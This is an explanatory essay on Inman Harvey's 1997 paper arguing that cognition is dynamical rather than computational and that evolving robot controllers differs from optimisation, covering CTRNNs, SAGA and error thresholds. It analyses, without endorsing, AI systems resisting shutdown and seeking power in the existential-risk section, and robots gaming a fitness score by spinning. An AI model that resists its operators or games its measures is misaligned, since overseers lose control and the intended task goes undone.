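# Inman Harvey's "Cognition is not computation; evolution is not optimisation" (1997)

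## What the 1997 paper says and the background it needs

*Cognition is not computation; Evolution is not optimisation* (1997) is a six-page conference paper by Inman Harvey, then a researcher at the University of Sussex. It is about evolutionary robotics, the design of robot control systems by artificial evolution instead of by hand. Harvey claims that a robot's nervous system should be a dynamical system, not a device that computes outputs from inputs. A dynamical system is a set of variables, each changing at a rate that depends on the current values of all of them. He also claims that evolving such systems over the long term requires something other than a standard genetic algorithm, a search method that scores a population of coded designs, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats.

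Harvey wrote the paper as an overview for ICANN'97, a conference on artificial neural networks held in Lausanne in October 1997. It appears on pages 685–690 of the proceedings, *Artificial Neural Networks* (edited by Gerstner, Germond and colleagues, 1997), in the part on robotics and autonomous agents. An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Engineers mostly use one to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Harvey argued to an audience of neural network researchers that this use, however successful, is the wrong model for a robot's brain.

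### The abstract and the title

In the abstract, Harvey grants that neural networks can serve as computational input/output devices, but argues that "cognition requires not this but rather some method of implementing dynamical systems". More general networks, with feedback and with time built in, are one way to do this. They are difficult to design, so he suggests evolution as a possible approach. Evolving a complex robot controller inevitably takes a long time, which makes it impractical to start afresh with each new problem, so earlier results will have to be adapted step by step. He concludes that off-the-shelf optimising genetic algorithms, built for a different job, are "not appropriate unless adjusted to their new role".

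The title is much stronger than the abstract. "Evolution is not optimisation" reads as a thesis about evolution in general, but Harvey's point in the abstract is a practical one about one kind of software in one kind of project, and he allows that the software will do once someone has adjusted it. A biologist who thinks natural selection does optimise could accept all of this. The title and abstract are closer on cognition, since "requires not this" is already a strong claim. Even so, Harvey offers recurrent networks as *one* way to build a dynamical system and evolution as *a possible* way to find them, and he does not deny that networks compute. He was just as careful in *Untimed and Misrepresented* (Harvey, 1992), a technical report that the 1997 paper cites, where he added that some part of the human brain might well be usefully interpreted as doing parallel computation.

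Much of the argument depends on what Harvey means by "computation". On his old home page he lists among his "pet hates" the careless use of "information", "learning" and "particularly `computation'". His own sense of the word, clear from the 1992 report, is close to the textbook one, which is working out the right output for a given input by a procedure where the order of the steps matters but their duration does not. A slow computer and a fast one running the same program therefore do the same computation. Harvey thinks that duration does matter in a nervous system.

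The paper has only nine references. To support his view of cognition, Harvey cites two papers by Randall Beer, who studied simulated agents as dynamical systems, and one by the philosopher Tim van Gelder called "What might cognition be if not computation". On evolution, he cites an account of the Sussex group's evolved robots and Adrian Thompson's report of an evolved electronic circuit. None of the nine is a work on the theory of genetic algorithms, which Harvey had set out elsewhere. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a Sussex colleague, writes in *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators* that Harvey also stressed in the 1997 paper that robot controllers should work over a wide range of timescales.

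### Robots with a world model and robots without one

Harvey was attacking the view that cognition is the manipulation of representations by computational mechanisms. Michael Wheeler, also at Sussex, called this the "received opinion" of cognitive science. In *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, Wheeler argued for the dynamical alternative as well.

In robotics, the received opinion came with a standard layout, often called sense-model-plan-act. Harvey describes it as three modules in a row. A perception module turns sensor readings into a model of the world, a planning module uses that model to decide what to do, and an action module turns the decision into motor commands. To cross a room with a chair in it, such a robot locates the chair, enters it on an internal map, works out a path around it, and drives along the path. If someone moves the chair halfway through,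 the map is wrong and the robot has to begin the cycle again.

In the 1986 paper that Harvey cites, Rodney Brooks of MIT divided the problem differently, building a controller from layers that each produce a complete behaviour and have their own route from sensors to motors. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, a layer above it makes the robot wander, and a higher one makes it head for distant places. Higher layers can override the signals of lower ones, but the lower ones keep running, so a robot with a broken exploring layer still avoids chairs. No module holds a full map of the room, and the robot responds to a chair when its sensors detect it.

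Harvey shared the emphasis on a robot that is embodied and situated, meaning that it has a body and interacts continuously with its environment. But dropping the world model leaves open what should go between the robot's sensors and its motors. Harvey put this question in 1992 as "What to put in the Black Box?" Di Paolo remarks that behaviour-based designs like Brooks's can perform impressively but stay mostly reactive, because what the robot does depends largely on what it senses at that moment. He adds that computational and dynamical descriptions often fit such robots equally well. To see a difference, one needs a controller with internal activity that isn't simply a response to its current input.

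### Networks that change in time

In a feedforward network, signals pass in one direction, from the input units through any intermediate layers to the output units. Once the weights are fixed, the same input always gives the same output, regardless of earlier inputs. A recurrent network has connections that loop back, so its activity at one moment affects its activity at the next.

Recurrence alone was not enough for Harvey. The networks in common use in 1992, he complained, either gave every signal a delay of exactly one time step or updated one randomly chosen unit at a time, and in both cases real durations dropped out. He wanted connections whose delays could take any value, as their weights could. The model that evolutionary roboticists settled on puts the timing in the units instead. It is the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, which *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence*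 (2014) traces to work by Beer and John Gallagher in 1992. Each unit *i* obeys the equation

τ_i dy_i/dt = −y_i + Σ_j w_ji σ(y_j + θ_j) + I_i

where:

- y_i is the state of unit *i*, by analogy with the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, and dy_i/dt is the rate at which it changes;
- τ_i is the unit's time constant: the larger it is, the more slowly the unit responds;
- w_ji is the strength of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, positive or negative, and the sum Σ_j runs over all units, including *i* itself;
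- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that σ(y_j + θ_j) is the output, or firing rate, of unit *j*;
- θ_j is a bias, which shifts the level at which unit *j* switches on;
- I_i is input from outside, such as a sensor reading.

The term −y_i makes each unit drift back towards zero when nothing drives it. Because every unit has its own τ, fast and slow processes can run at the same time in one network. This is the wide range of timescales that Di Paolo found in the 1997 paper. Animals have such a range too, and Di Paolo puts the fast rhythms of single nerve cells at 10 to 100 milliseconds and acts of behaviour at a few seconds.

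A single unit is enough to show what feedback does. Give it a connection to itself of strength 6, a bias of −3 and no input. Its equation is then τ dy/dt = −y + 6σ(y − 3), and it rests wherever the right-hand side is zero. That happens at three values of y: about 0.42, exactly 3, and about 5.58. The middle one is unstable. At a value slightly above 3 the right-hand side is positive and y keeps climbing; slightly below, it is negative and y keeps falling. The outer two are stable, since y returns to them after a small push. So the unit settles either at 0.42, with an output of about 0.07, or at 5.58, with an output of about 0.93. (The self-connection has to be stronger than 4 for this to work. At 4 or below there is only one resting state.)

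If the unit starts at 0.42 and receives an input of 1 for two time constants, y rises to about 1.8, then falls back to 0.42 when the input stops. If the input lasts for four time constants, y rises past 3, and when the input stops it continues to 5.58 and stays there. The output is then 0.07 in the first case and 0.93 in the second, although the input is zero in both, so the output depends on past as well as present input.

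Memory by itself does not separate a dynamical system from a computational one, since computers contain billions of two-state memories. The difference between two time constants and four illustrates Harvey's point better. The strength of the input and the order of events were the same both times, so the change in duration alone changed the result.

In a robot, the network's inputs depend partly on earlier movements, so one cannot predict the robot's behaviour from the network alone. Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, gives the usual model of this loop. If x is the state of the body in its surroundings and ι the internal state of the agent, the motor command π(ι) changes the outside state to x′ = f(x, π(ι)), the sensors deliver a reading h(x′), and the internal state becomes ι′ = φ(ι, h(x′)). Then the loop repeats. His model uses discrete steps, but he expects most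 of the qualitative ideas to carry over to continuous time.

Harvey cites a theorem, proved by Ken-ichi Funahashi and Yuichi Nakamura in 1993, that CTRNNs can approximate any sufficiently smooth dynamical system over any finite period. For a system with *n* variables and any margin of error, however small, there is a CTRNN with *n* output units and some number of hidden units whose output units, started from suitable values, stay within that margin of the system's path for the whole period. This is reassuring for someone who thinks that cognition needs dynamical systems, because choosing CTRNNs rules out very little.

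The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. It gives no practical method for finding one, and the number of hidden units may be very large. It also doesn't cover behaviour after the finite stretch of time ends. Using it requires knowing which dynamical system to copy, whereas a robot designer usually knows only that the robot should reach the light or avoid the wall.

### Why evolve them, and how

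CTRNNs are difficult to design. A fully connected network of six units has 36 weights, six time constants and six biases. All of them interact, and changing one can turn a steady state into an oscillation elsewhere in the network. Methods for training recurrent networks by small corrections existed in 1997, but in their usual form they need target outputs for each moment. Evolution needs only a score for the behaviour as a whole. That makes it a reasonable choice for robots, though the argument supports little more than the abstract's description of it as a "possible approach".

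A genetic algorithm works on genotypes, strings of symbols or numbers that each encode one design. Di Paolo gives a complete example, in which simulated two-wheeled robots had to approach a series of lights. He kept a population of 30. Each genotype was a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the program scaled up into the weights, time constants and other settings of a network. One cycle, or generation, went like this:

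1. Build the network from each genotype, put it in a robot, and test the robot in four separate trials. A trial consisted of six lights, one after another.
2. Score the robot. At each moment it earned 1 − d/D, where d was its distance from the light and D its distance at the start, and it earned nothing if it was further away than when it began. Its fitness was its average over the four trials minus one standard deviation, which favours robots that do well consistently.
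3. Rank the population and copy the top ten unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the other twenty places with offspring of those ten, after small random changes, or mutations.

Many genetic algorithms also use recombination, which splices together parts of two parents' genotypes. Di Paolo left it out.

He ran the cycle for 2,000 generations, and fitness levelled off after about 1,000. With thirty robots per generation and four trials per robot, the full run came to 240,000 trials. A computer can simulate these quickly, but on a physical robot, at a minute per trial, they would take more than five months of running day and night, even though steering towards a light is about as simple as a robot's task gets.

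Those numbers illustrate Harvey's remark that evolution inevitably takes a long time. If five months' work goes into approaching lights, and the next task is to approach lights while avoiding chairs, it makes sense to start from the existing population rather than from random genotypes. But the members of that population descend from a few successful ancestors and closely resemble one another. A textbook genetic algorithm suits such a population poorly, because people usually start it from a random spread of designs and stop it when the population becomes uniform. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1993), in *Genetic Convergence in a Species of Evolved Robot Control Architectures*, had already analysed how evolving robot controllers differs from the usual problems of function optimisation. Harvey's proposed remedy was a framework he called Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithms (SAGA).

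## The conceptual case against cognition as computation

Harvey's reasons for preferring dynamical systems go back to his 1992 report. There he referred readers to Hubert Dreyfus, James Gibson and others for refutations of the view that the mind is a computer, and concentrated on how that view had affected neural network research. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* (2005) he repeated much of this material and expanded a passing remark about cricket balls into an argument about prediction. Between them the two texts contain separate arguments about time, prediction and representation, and a reader can accept any one without the others.

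### Time

Harvey suspects that computationalists picture life as something like a word processor. The program waits, sometimes for very long periods, until someone presses a key. Then it displays a letter almost at once and waits again. The waiting plays no part in the computation, and ideally the response would take no time.

Harvey thinks the computational picture explains why the neural networks of the time ignored how long processes really take. Researchers thought of a network as a parallel computer, which has to keep its parts in step, so they ran many networks on a clock. They updated others, such as Hopfield networks, at random, waited for the network to settle into a stable pattern, and took that pattern as the answer, regardless of how the network reached it or how long it took.

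Harvey considered the defence that every model simplifies and that researchers could add time later. He replied that clocked networks are a complicated special case of real-time networks, and that researchers should have left them for later. Making thousands of separate physical units change at the same instant takes a lot of machinery, because a clock signal has to reach all of them. He is right about hardware, but clocked networks are much easier to analyse on paper, as he admits, and that was a fair reason to begin with them.

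Some biological evidence also supported Harvey. The neurophysiologist Moshe Abeles had discussed experiments in which the exact timing of single nerve impulses mattered, as did the simultaneous arrival of signals by separate routes. Harvey accepted that firing rates might explain most of early sensory processing, but thought it perverse to assume the same for the whole brain. Di Paolo cites the 1997 paper on the need for many timescales, a point one can accept without accepting the title's claim that cognition is not computation.

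Wheeler, following van Gelder, makes the argument more exact using the Turing machine, the mathematical model underlying the theory of computation. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and a table determines what it does at each step. The theory does not specify how long a step takes or how long the machine stays in a state. Someone could halt the machine for a year halfway through and still get the right answer, but a walking robot would probably fall over if its controller stopped for even a second.

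An obvious objection is that some computers do have to respond on time. A program that controls a car's brakes must respond within milliseconds, and a correct answer that comes late is a failure. Wheeler discusses real-time systems in a footnote, where he argues that the complexity of their algorithms shows how badly time fits with digital computation. This argument is weak because the complexity shows only that real-time programming is difficult, as a lot of programming is.

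Harvey's own robots pose a harder problem. He explains in the 2005 essay that in many of the experiments the neural network was simulated in real time on a computer. In 1992 he had pointed out that one can calculate the path of a cricket ball without claiming that the ball is a computer. But unlike a simulated ball, which can't break a window, a simulated nervous system can steer a robot. The controller in such an experiment is a digital program, and it works as long as it keeps up with real time.

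The argument still supports a claim about explanation. An explanation of why the robot turned when it did must include durations, which an ordered list of steps leaves out. This is a good reason to study timed networks, but it doesn't show that a computer is the wrong thing to put in a robot.

### Eclipses and animals

An astronomer follows a procedure to predict the next eclipse of the moon, but the sun, moon and earth don't follow one. In the 2005 essay, Harvey makes the same point about a cook, who follows a recipe while the ingredients just rise in the oven. Likewise, if someone wrote a program that predicted what a small creature would do, it would not follow that the creature, or its brain, was running anything like that program. Predicting the creature's next movement is a problem for the person studying it, just as predicting the eclipse is a problem for the astronomer and not for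 the solar system.

Harvey is right that this inference fails. Meteorologists predict the weather with computers, but that doesn't show that clouds compute. Few computationalists rely on the inference, however. They hold that brains, unlike moons, contain states that stand for things and process those states in ways that fit what they stand for. Van Gelder's definition of computation, which Wheeler quotes, requires "semantically appropriate manipulations of representations". An abacus and a falling stone both obey the laws of physics, but only the abacus has parts that stand for numbers. The eclipse example doesn't show whether a brain is more like the abacus or the stone.

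The comparison with the moon is also weaker than it looks, because the moon has no wants or needs. Harvey says elsewhere in the essay that evolution has produced organisms that have both, and whose behaviour tends to satisfy them. An animal doesn't have to predict its own next movement, but it does have to find food, and it might do so by working out where the food is.

Harvey describes one of Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, a toy cart with two light sensors in front and a motor for each back wheel. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel spin faster. When a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel speeds up and the cart turns left towards the lamp. It will also follow a moving lamp. An observer naturally says that the cart is looking for light, although nothing in it calculates a direction.

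A computationalist could still say that the wiring computes a difference in brightness. Van Gelder accepts this broad sense, in which any device that turns one quantity into another computes, and says he never meant to deny it. Wheeler adds that this sense is too weak to explain cognition. If the cart computes merely because its wheel speeds depend on light, it is hard to see why the moon doesn't compute as well.

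### The steam-engine governor

Van Gelder's main example, in the 1992 paper that Harvey cites, is the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The load on an engine and the pressure in its boiler keep changing, so something has to adjust the throttle valve continually. Watt's governor is a vertical spindle that the engine turns, with two hinged arms that each carry a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the linkage opens the valve.

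Wheeler sets out what van Gelder thinks a computational governor would do instead:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed, calculate the change in the valve setting, and make it.
4. Go back to step 1.

Each part of this device passes a result to the next part, and each result stands for something, such as a speed or a pressure. Watt's governor has no separate stages of measuring, calculating and acting. The natural description of it is an equation for the angle θ between the arms and the vertical. If the arms hinge at the centre of the spindle, it is

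θ″ = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here Ω is the speed of the spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r a measure of friction, while θ′ and θ″ are the speed and acceleration of the angle. The first term describes the outward push on the balls, the second the downward pull of gravity, and the third the friction that damps their swinging. In the engine's own equation, θ affects how Ω changes because it determines the valve setting. The state of each system therefore continuously determines how the other changes, a relation van Gelder calls coupling.

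Van Gelder gives two reasons for rejecting the natural objection that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. The first is that the angle corresponds to the speed only when the speed is steady. The equation then gives cos θ = g/(lΩ²), so arms 40 cm long sit at about 47° at 57 turns a minute and 60° at 67 turns. If the load drops and the spindle jumps from 57 turns to 67, the arms are still at 47° for a moment, and anyone reading the speed from the angle would get it wrong just when the governor has to correct the speed. The second reason is that the angle is a cause of the speed as well as an effect of it.

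Neither reason is decisive. A thermometer represents the temperature even though it lags behind sudden changes, and a speedometer represents a car's speed even though its reading affects that speed through the driver. The example does show that a device can control something well, and that an engineer can explain completely how it does so without mentioning representations.

Wheeler extends the lesson to people and animals because they too interact constantly with a changing environment. But a governor responds only to the engine it is attached to, while people also plan for next year and do algebra. Wheeler reports that Beer, whose work on simulated agents Harvey also cites, thought a computational theory might be correct for this kind of deliberate reasoning. Wheeler himself suggests that such reasoning is a late addition to a much older ability to act in the world. If so, the governor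 may be a good model for catching a ball, but it provides little evidence about how people do algebra.

### Who reads a representation?

Harvey's argument about representation starts from ordinary symbols. A person Q uses a symbol P to stand for an object R when communicating with another person, S. The same P can mean different things to different people, so anyone who talks about representation should be able to name Q and S. This is easy in a computer program, where a programmer calls a variable pop_size and it represents the size of a population to her and to anyone else who reads the code.

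The input and output units of a neural network also represent whatever their designer decides. According to Harvey, the units in between represent something only if an observer divides the network into modules and treats one module (Q) as sending messages to another (S). But a network can usually be divided in many ways, each giving different senders, receivers and messages. He concludes that "this network contains internal representations" is shorthand for "I propose to divide it up like this".

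Harvey applies the argument to robot building, warning against labelling the output of an infrared sensor "distance-to-wall". The sensor produces a voltage that depends on distance, the surrounding light and the material of the wall. The label makes sense to the designer, who may then build a controller that fails in front of a different wall.

Harvey accepts that talk of representations might be useful in some circumstances, but says only experiments can show when. He borrows a distinction from David Marr, a pioneer of the computational study of vision, between problems that an algorithm can solve piece by piece and problems that can be solved only by many processes acting at once. Both kinds may well occur in brains. So he answers no to the question "Are representations needed?", meaning that nobody should assume in advance that every part of a brain has them.

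The main reply is that a state can represent something because of its causal role, even if nobody reads it. Harvey supplied a test case, a plant that follows the sun by day and turns overnight to face the place where the sun will rise. He wrote in 2005 that some of these plants take only a couple of days to learn a new direction. Ron Chrisley and Chris Thornton told Wheeler that such plants have representations of the sun. Wheeler thought this showed how empty the word "representation" had become. He argued that if it covers the plant, it soon covers anything with an internal state, including an industrial distillation column, whose chemical concentrations affect how it responds later.

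But a definition could fall between Harvey's strict one and the empty one. We could say that an internal state represents a thing when the thing shaped the state, the state guides behaviour towards the thing in its absence, and the behaviour can miss. The plant then qualifies, because past sunrises shaped a state that turns it in the dark, and after a sudden change it faces the wrong way for a day or two. The distillation column doesn't qualify, because its concentrations don't direct it towards anything. Watt's governor doesn't either, because the engine is never absent. Harvey invited other people to spell out their criteria, and this definition doesn't specify a Q or S. It still doesn't support the computational view, because the state in the plant could be a single chemical concentration that rises and falls smoothly, without any algorithm.

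A definition by causal role still needs parts to which one can assign roles, so Harvey's point about dividing networks applies here too. He considers the suggestion that some divisions are more natural than others, for example those with many connections inside each module and few between modules. He observes that the usual division into layers fails this test. In a standard feedforward network, all connections run between layers. This shows that layers are not modules in this sense, but not that all divisions are equally good. One can compare divisions experimentally by altering a candidate part and checking whether the behaviour changes as one would expect from the part's supposed role.

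Harvey seems to need some such standard himself. In the 2005 essay he reports as a finding that analysis of evolved robot networks typically reveals no perception module and no planning module. If modules existed only in an observer's description, this could hardly be a finding, because an observer could always draw a boundary and call what lay inside it a perception module. The finding makes sense only if networks have or lack modules as a matter of fact, which leaves open whether any given network has them.

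By 2008 Harvey thought much of the quarrel was verbal. *Misrepresentations*, his conference paper of that year, suggested that people in cognitive science and AI were wasting time by using "representation" in several incompatible senses. He thought interesting problems would remain once they sorted out the language, and that artificial life methods would suit those problems well.

### Motives and existential risk

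Harvey has since applied similar ideas to the fear that AI might destroy humanity. In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024), he divides the techniques of AI into a computational tradition and a cybernetic one, which took its ideas from feedback, control and living things. He credits the cybernetic tradition with making deep learning possible, a more generous view of neural networks than in 1992, when he complained that the field was stuck in the computer metaphor. He now sees the trouble in how people frame the problems, because they have overwhelmingly set out to build tools for humans to use. He argues that such tools have no agency or motivations of their own ("the robots could not care less"), so any risk is exclusively the fault of the human users.

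This extends the argument about eclipses, in which the astronomer wants to know the date of the eclipse and her computer has no interest in it. Harvey had already ended the 2005 essay by contrasting superb tools for humans with autonomous robots, for which he thought the computational approach was unsuitable. Applying the argument to existential risk requires a further premise about where wants come from. In 2005 he held that words like "goal" and "desire" properly apply to living creatures, whose primary goal is survival, and can be extended to artificial creatures only with caution. On that view, a robot that had to keep itself going would be a better candidate for having its own motives than a language model that answers questions.

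Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, similarly distinguishes organisms, which maintain and reproduce themselves, from current AI systems, which don't. He is less reassured by this distinction because he thinks digital systems could acquire the kind of agency organisms have without being especially intelligent. He considers this a more plausible and immediate threat than runaway superintelligence.

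A more direct challenge comes from the argument about power-seeking, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review in *Artificial Intelligence*. On certain assumptions, advanced AI systems would probably seek power in dangerous ways whatever their goals, because a system can achieve more of almost anything if it keeps running and has plenty of resources. Steve Omohundro similarly predicted in 2008 that AI systems would develop "basic drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. *Moral zombies* objects that the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests that an algorithm feels a pull towards something as a person does.

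Harvey could make the same objection, but it doesn't answer the argument about power-seeking. Power-seeking requires only a system that chooses its actions by their expected effect on some target and can work out that being switched off would lower its score on that target. Such a system could resist its operators without caring about anything. The argument depends on contested assumptions about what advanced systems will be like, but if they hold, the absence of motives in Harvey's sense offers little protection. Blaming the users does little to resolve the problem either, since they could be entirely responsible for a system whose behaviour none of them intended or could stop.

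## Population theory and the claim that evolution is not optimisation

The second half of Harvey's title is about how to find a good dynamical system for a robot. He thought that artificial evolution might find one, but that people had designed the usual genetic algorithms for a different task.

### What Harvey means by optimisation

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) describe that job in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*. An engineer has a fixed number of quantities to choose, such as the thickness of each panel in an aircraft wing. A genotype of fixed length can encode every possible design, so the engineer knows the space of candidates in advance, however large it is. The algorithm starts from a random population spread thinly across the whole space. Recombination mixes parts of the better designs, and over the generations the population gathers in one region that, with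 luck, contains the best design or one close to it. By then its members are nearly identical, so recombining them produces little that is new, and the engineer ends the run.

Harvey had in mind a longer project in which designers would keep giving the robot new tasks, without knowing at the start what the later ones would be. Harder tasks would probably need bigger networks, and therefore longer genotypes. If genotypes can grow without limit, no random starting population can sample all the possibilities. Setting an upper limit doesn't solve the problem, because early samples are still a poor guide to where to look. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a circuit with up to 20 components. An engineer who knows how well a 10-component design works can predict very little about how well the same design would work with ten more components.

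This is a second reason, besides saving time, to begin each task with the population that mastered the previous one. Such a population is converged, meaning its members have nearly the same genotype. In Harvey's scheme populations are normally converged, and he calls such a population a species. Harvey and colleagues wrote in 1993 that the question in evolution is "where shall we go to from here?" rather than "what is best?"

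### The rules of SAGA

Harvey introduced SAGA in 1991 to work out how a genetic algorithm behaves when genotypes can grow longer. SAGA keeps the usual cycle of scoring, copying and mutating but changes the rules for each step.

Any change in length between parent and offspring should be small. A network that gains one unit usually behaves much like its parent, but one that gains fifty random units at once has almost certainly lost its parent's abilities. Thompson and colleagues allow a larger change if it does not harm the network's behaviour, such as duplicating a stretch of genotype with no immediate effect. Later mutations can then alter one copy while the other keeps its original function.

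In a converged population, mutation becomes the main source of variety, whereas the textbooks of the time treated it as a background process. Parents differ in only a few places, so recombination has little to mix, though it can still bring together two useful mutations that arose in different parents.

Selection should depend on rank, not raw score. One way to do this is tournament selection, in which the program picks two members at random and makes the higher scorer a parent, then chooses a second parent in the same way. Their offspring replaces a randomly chosen member. The best member wins every tournament it enters, so it leaves about twice as many offspring as the average, however large or small its lead. If the number of offspring were proportional to the score, a robot scoring 101 among others scoring 100 would leave only about 1% more offspring than they do. Thompson and colleagues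 also warn against relying on the common practice of always keeping the top scorer, because tests of real hardware are noisy and the top scorer may just have been lucky.

The remaining rule is to set the mutation rate just below the error threshold, above which selection can no longer keep the best genotype in the population.

### The error threshold

Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster worked out the threshold for molecules that copy themselves, as part of their research on early evolution. Suppose that the best genotype leaves *s* times as many offspring as any other, that it has *L* symbols, and that each symbol mutates with probability *m*. An offspring is an exact copy only if none of the *L* symbols changes, which has probability (1 − m)^L. While the best genotype is rare, its share of the population therefore grows or shrinks each generation by a factor of s(1 − m)^L. It persists if

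s(1 − m)^L > 1

Taking logarithms gives ln(s) + L ln(1 − m) > 0. When *m* is small, ln(1 − m) is very close to −m, so the condition becomes

m < ln(s)/L

With s = 2 and L = 100, the limit is about 0.007. At that rate half the offspring are exact copies, which just cancels the twofold advantage. If the genotype grows to 1,000 symbols and the mutation rate stays the same, the chance of an exact copy falls to (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand, and the population loses its best genotype almost at once. To keep that genotype, the designer has to cut the rate to about 0.0007.

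In both cases the limit is about 0.7 mutations per genotype. This is why SAGA fixes the number of mutations per genotype, whereas the usual practice was to use a rate of 0.01 or 0.001 per symbol regardless of length. The limit also depends on the selective advantage, which is why selection by rank matters. Without it, the limit would shift as the scores changed. For example, an advantage of 1% instead of 100% would lower the limit for 100 symbols to 0.0001 mutations per symbol.

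Even below the threshold, the best genotype doesn't take over completely. At m = 0.005, with s = 2 and L = 100, it settles at about a fifth of the population, and most of the rest are recent descendants with a few mutations. The population explores new genotypes through these mutants. A higher mutation rate produces more of them, so the best rate should be close to the threshold, where the population starts to lose what it has gained.

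The derivation assumes an infinite population, no recombination and a single best genotype with all others equally poor. In *Error Thresholds and their Relation to Optimal Mutation Rates*, Ochoa, Harvey and Buxton calculated a limit of 0.005 instead of 0.007 for a population of 100, and their simulations gave 0.006. Thompson and colleagues nevertheless recommended between one and five mutations per genotype. One reason was that parts of a genotype may have no effect. If 900 of 1,000 symbols do nothing, only the other 100 count towards *L*, and the rate per symbol can be ten times higher. The rule is rough because it is often hard to tell how much of a genotype does nothing.

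Ochoa and colleagues tested the rule on six problems. Each genotype was a string of bits divided into blocks, and its score was the number of consecutive blocks, starting from the left, that contained only 1s. They measured how many generations a random population took to find the string of all 1s at different mutation rates. They also started populations at that string and looked for the mutation rate at which they lost it. In five of the six problems, this threshold lay within the range of rates that found the string fastest, although the range was broad and the times varied a lot between runs. The sixth problem had only one block, so there was no partial progress to lose, and very high mutation rates worked best.

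Recombination lowered the threshold in every problem, although Thompson and colleagues had expected it to allow higher rates. The test is also awkward for Harvey's distinction, because it measures how quickly a genetic algorithm finds the best answer to a fixed problem from a random start. Harvey calls this optimisation, so the rule seems as useful to optimisers as to anyone else.

In *Error Thresholds in Genetic Algorithms*, a later study of more complicated problems, Ochoa found that the error threshold depended mainly on genotype length and the strength of selection. On one family of problems, it fell from 0.6 mutations per genotype at 20 bits to 0.4 at 28, so even the number per genotype isn't quite constant.

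### Neutral networks

With about one mutation per genotype, a converged population searches only its immediate surroundings, so one would expect it to get stuck at a local optimum, a genotype fitter than all its neighbours but less fit than one further away. Harvey answers that many mutations leave fitness unchanged. A set of genotypes of equal fitness connected by single mutations is called a neutral network (unrelated to neural networks).

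Thompson and colleagues give the example of a two-bit genotype whose fitness is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. No single mutation of 00 raises its fitness. But a mutation to 01 leaves fitness unchanged, and one more mutation then reaches 11.

The same thing happens in longer genotypes. A string of 100 bits has 100 neighbours, each one mutation away. The population can drift by chance to a neighbour of equal fitness, because selection doesn't distinguish between the two. The new genotype also has 100 neighbours, 99 of which were previously two mutations away. After many such steps the population may come within one mutation of an improvement, and selection then carries it there. A graph of fitness over time would show long flat stretches and sudden jumps. Smith, Husbands and O'Shea point out that a flat stretch may therefore reflect neutral change and not a search that is stuck.

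This depends on what can be reached from the neutral network. Symbols that never have any effect can drift forever without bringing anything new within reach. But there is evidence of useful neutrality outside biology. Raman and Wagner (2010), in *Evolvability of programmable hardware*, found that a commercially important class of electronic circuits has properties that matter for the evolvability of living things, in which large neutral networks are common.

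In 1993, Harvey and colleagues observed a converged population. They evolved networks that used two light sensors to guide a simulated robot to the centre of a round room and keep it there. After about 20 generations, the population's 60 genotypes were around 95% alike, but scores were still low. Scores rose sharply at about generation 30, then improved gradually. When the researchers stopped the run after 77 generations, all 60 genotypes were identical at 224 of their 330 bits, but the best genotype had changed considerably since the population converged.

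So the search can continue after convergence. But the run covered only one task and was not compared with a standard algorithm. Selection was abnormally strong for the time, as the researchers point out, with the top member expected to contribute nearly eight times the average to the next generation. The mutation rate of 0.9 bits per genotype, or about 0.003 per bit, was less unusual and lies between the two customary rates. Such an adjusted genetic algorithm fits the 1997 abstract better than it fits the title.

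### Does each stage optimise?

Every stage of SAGA still uses a score. In his 2005 essay, Harvey gives the example of a designer who wants robots to cross a crowded floor without bumping into anything, and scores them by how far they travel in a fixed time. The robots that evolve typically get high scores by spinning rapidly in a tight circle, so the designer has to change the score to give more credit for fairly straight movement and less for tight turns.

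This is hard to describe without the language of optimisation. Selection raised the number that the designer had chosen, but in a way that defeated the purpose of choosing it. Nothing in SAGA prevents this, and constant selection pressure and a well-chosen mutation rate should, if anything, make the population better at finding such tricks.

Harvey could reply that he never denied this about a single stage. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, accept that in the short term it can be useful to see a species' adaptations as solutions to particular problems, but they deny that an animal is a solution to a problem posed four billion years ago. No single score covers the whole history, because what counts as fit changes along the way. The same is true of a robot whose designers keep adding tasks.

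Whether the whole sequence counts as optimisation depends on the definition. Harvey's definition requires a fixed problem and a random start, so SAGA falls outside it almost automatically. But engineers also speak of optimising when they improve an existing design for a new purpose. In this looser sense, SAGA is a series of optimisations, each starting where the last one ended. Harvey's practical advice holds under either definition.

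Harvey and colleagues report that Kenneth De Jong, an early researcher on genetic algorithms, had already told a conference audience that it was a fallacy to equate them with function optimisation. He reminded the audience that John Holland, who originated the method, had wanted to design robust adaptive systems. The audience was surprised and sceptical. De Jong's argument shows that the method has other uses, but people can still use it to optimise, and the audience's surprise suggests that most of them did.

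Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, gives a different reason for separating evolution from engineering. Selection favoured any advantage the cheetah could gain, even though we say that evolution designed it for speed. Stealth or a different metabolism might have served as well, but a breeder who insists on speed rules out these alternatives. Toffoli concludes that genetic algorithms are superb for open-ended exploration but no better than competing methods at meeting a fixed specification.

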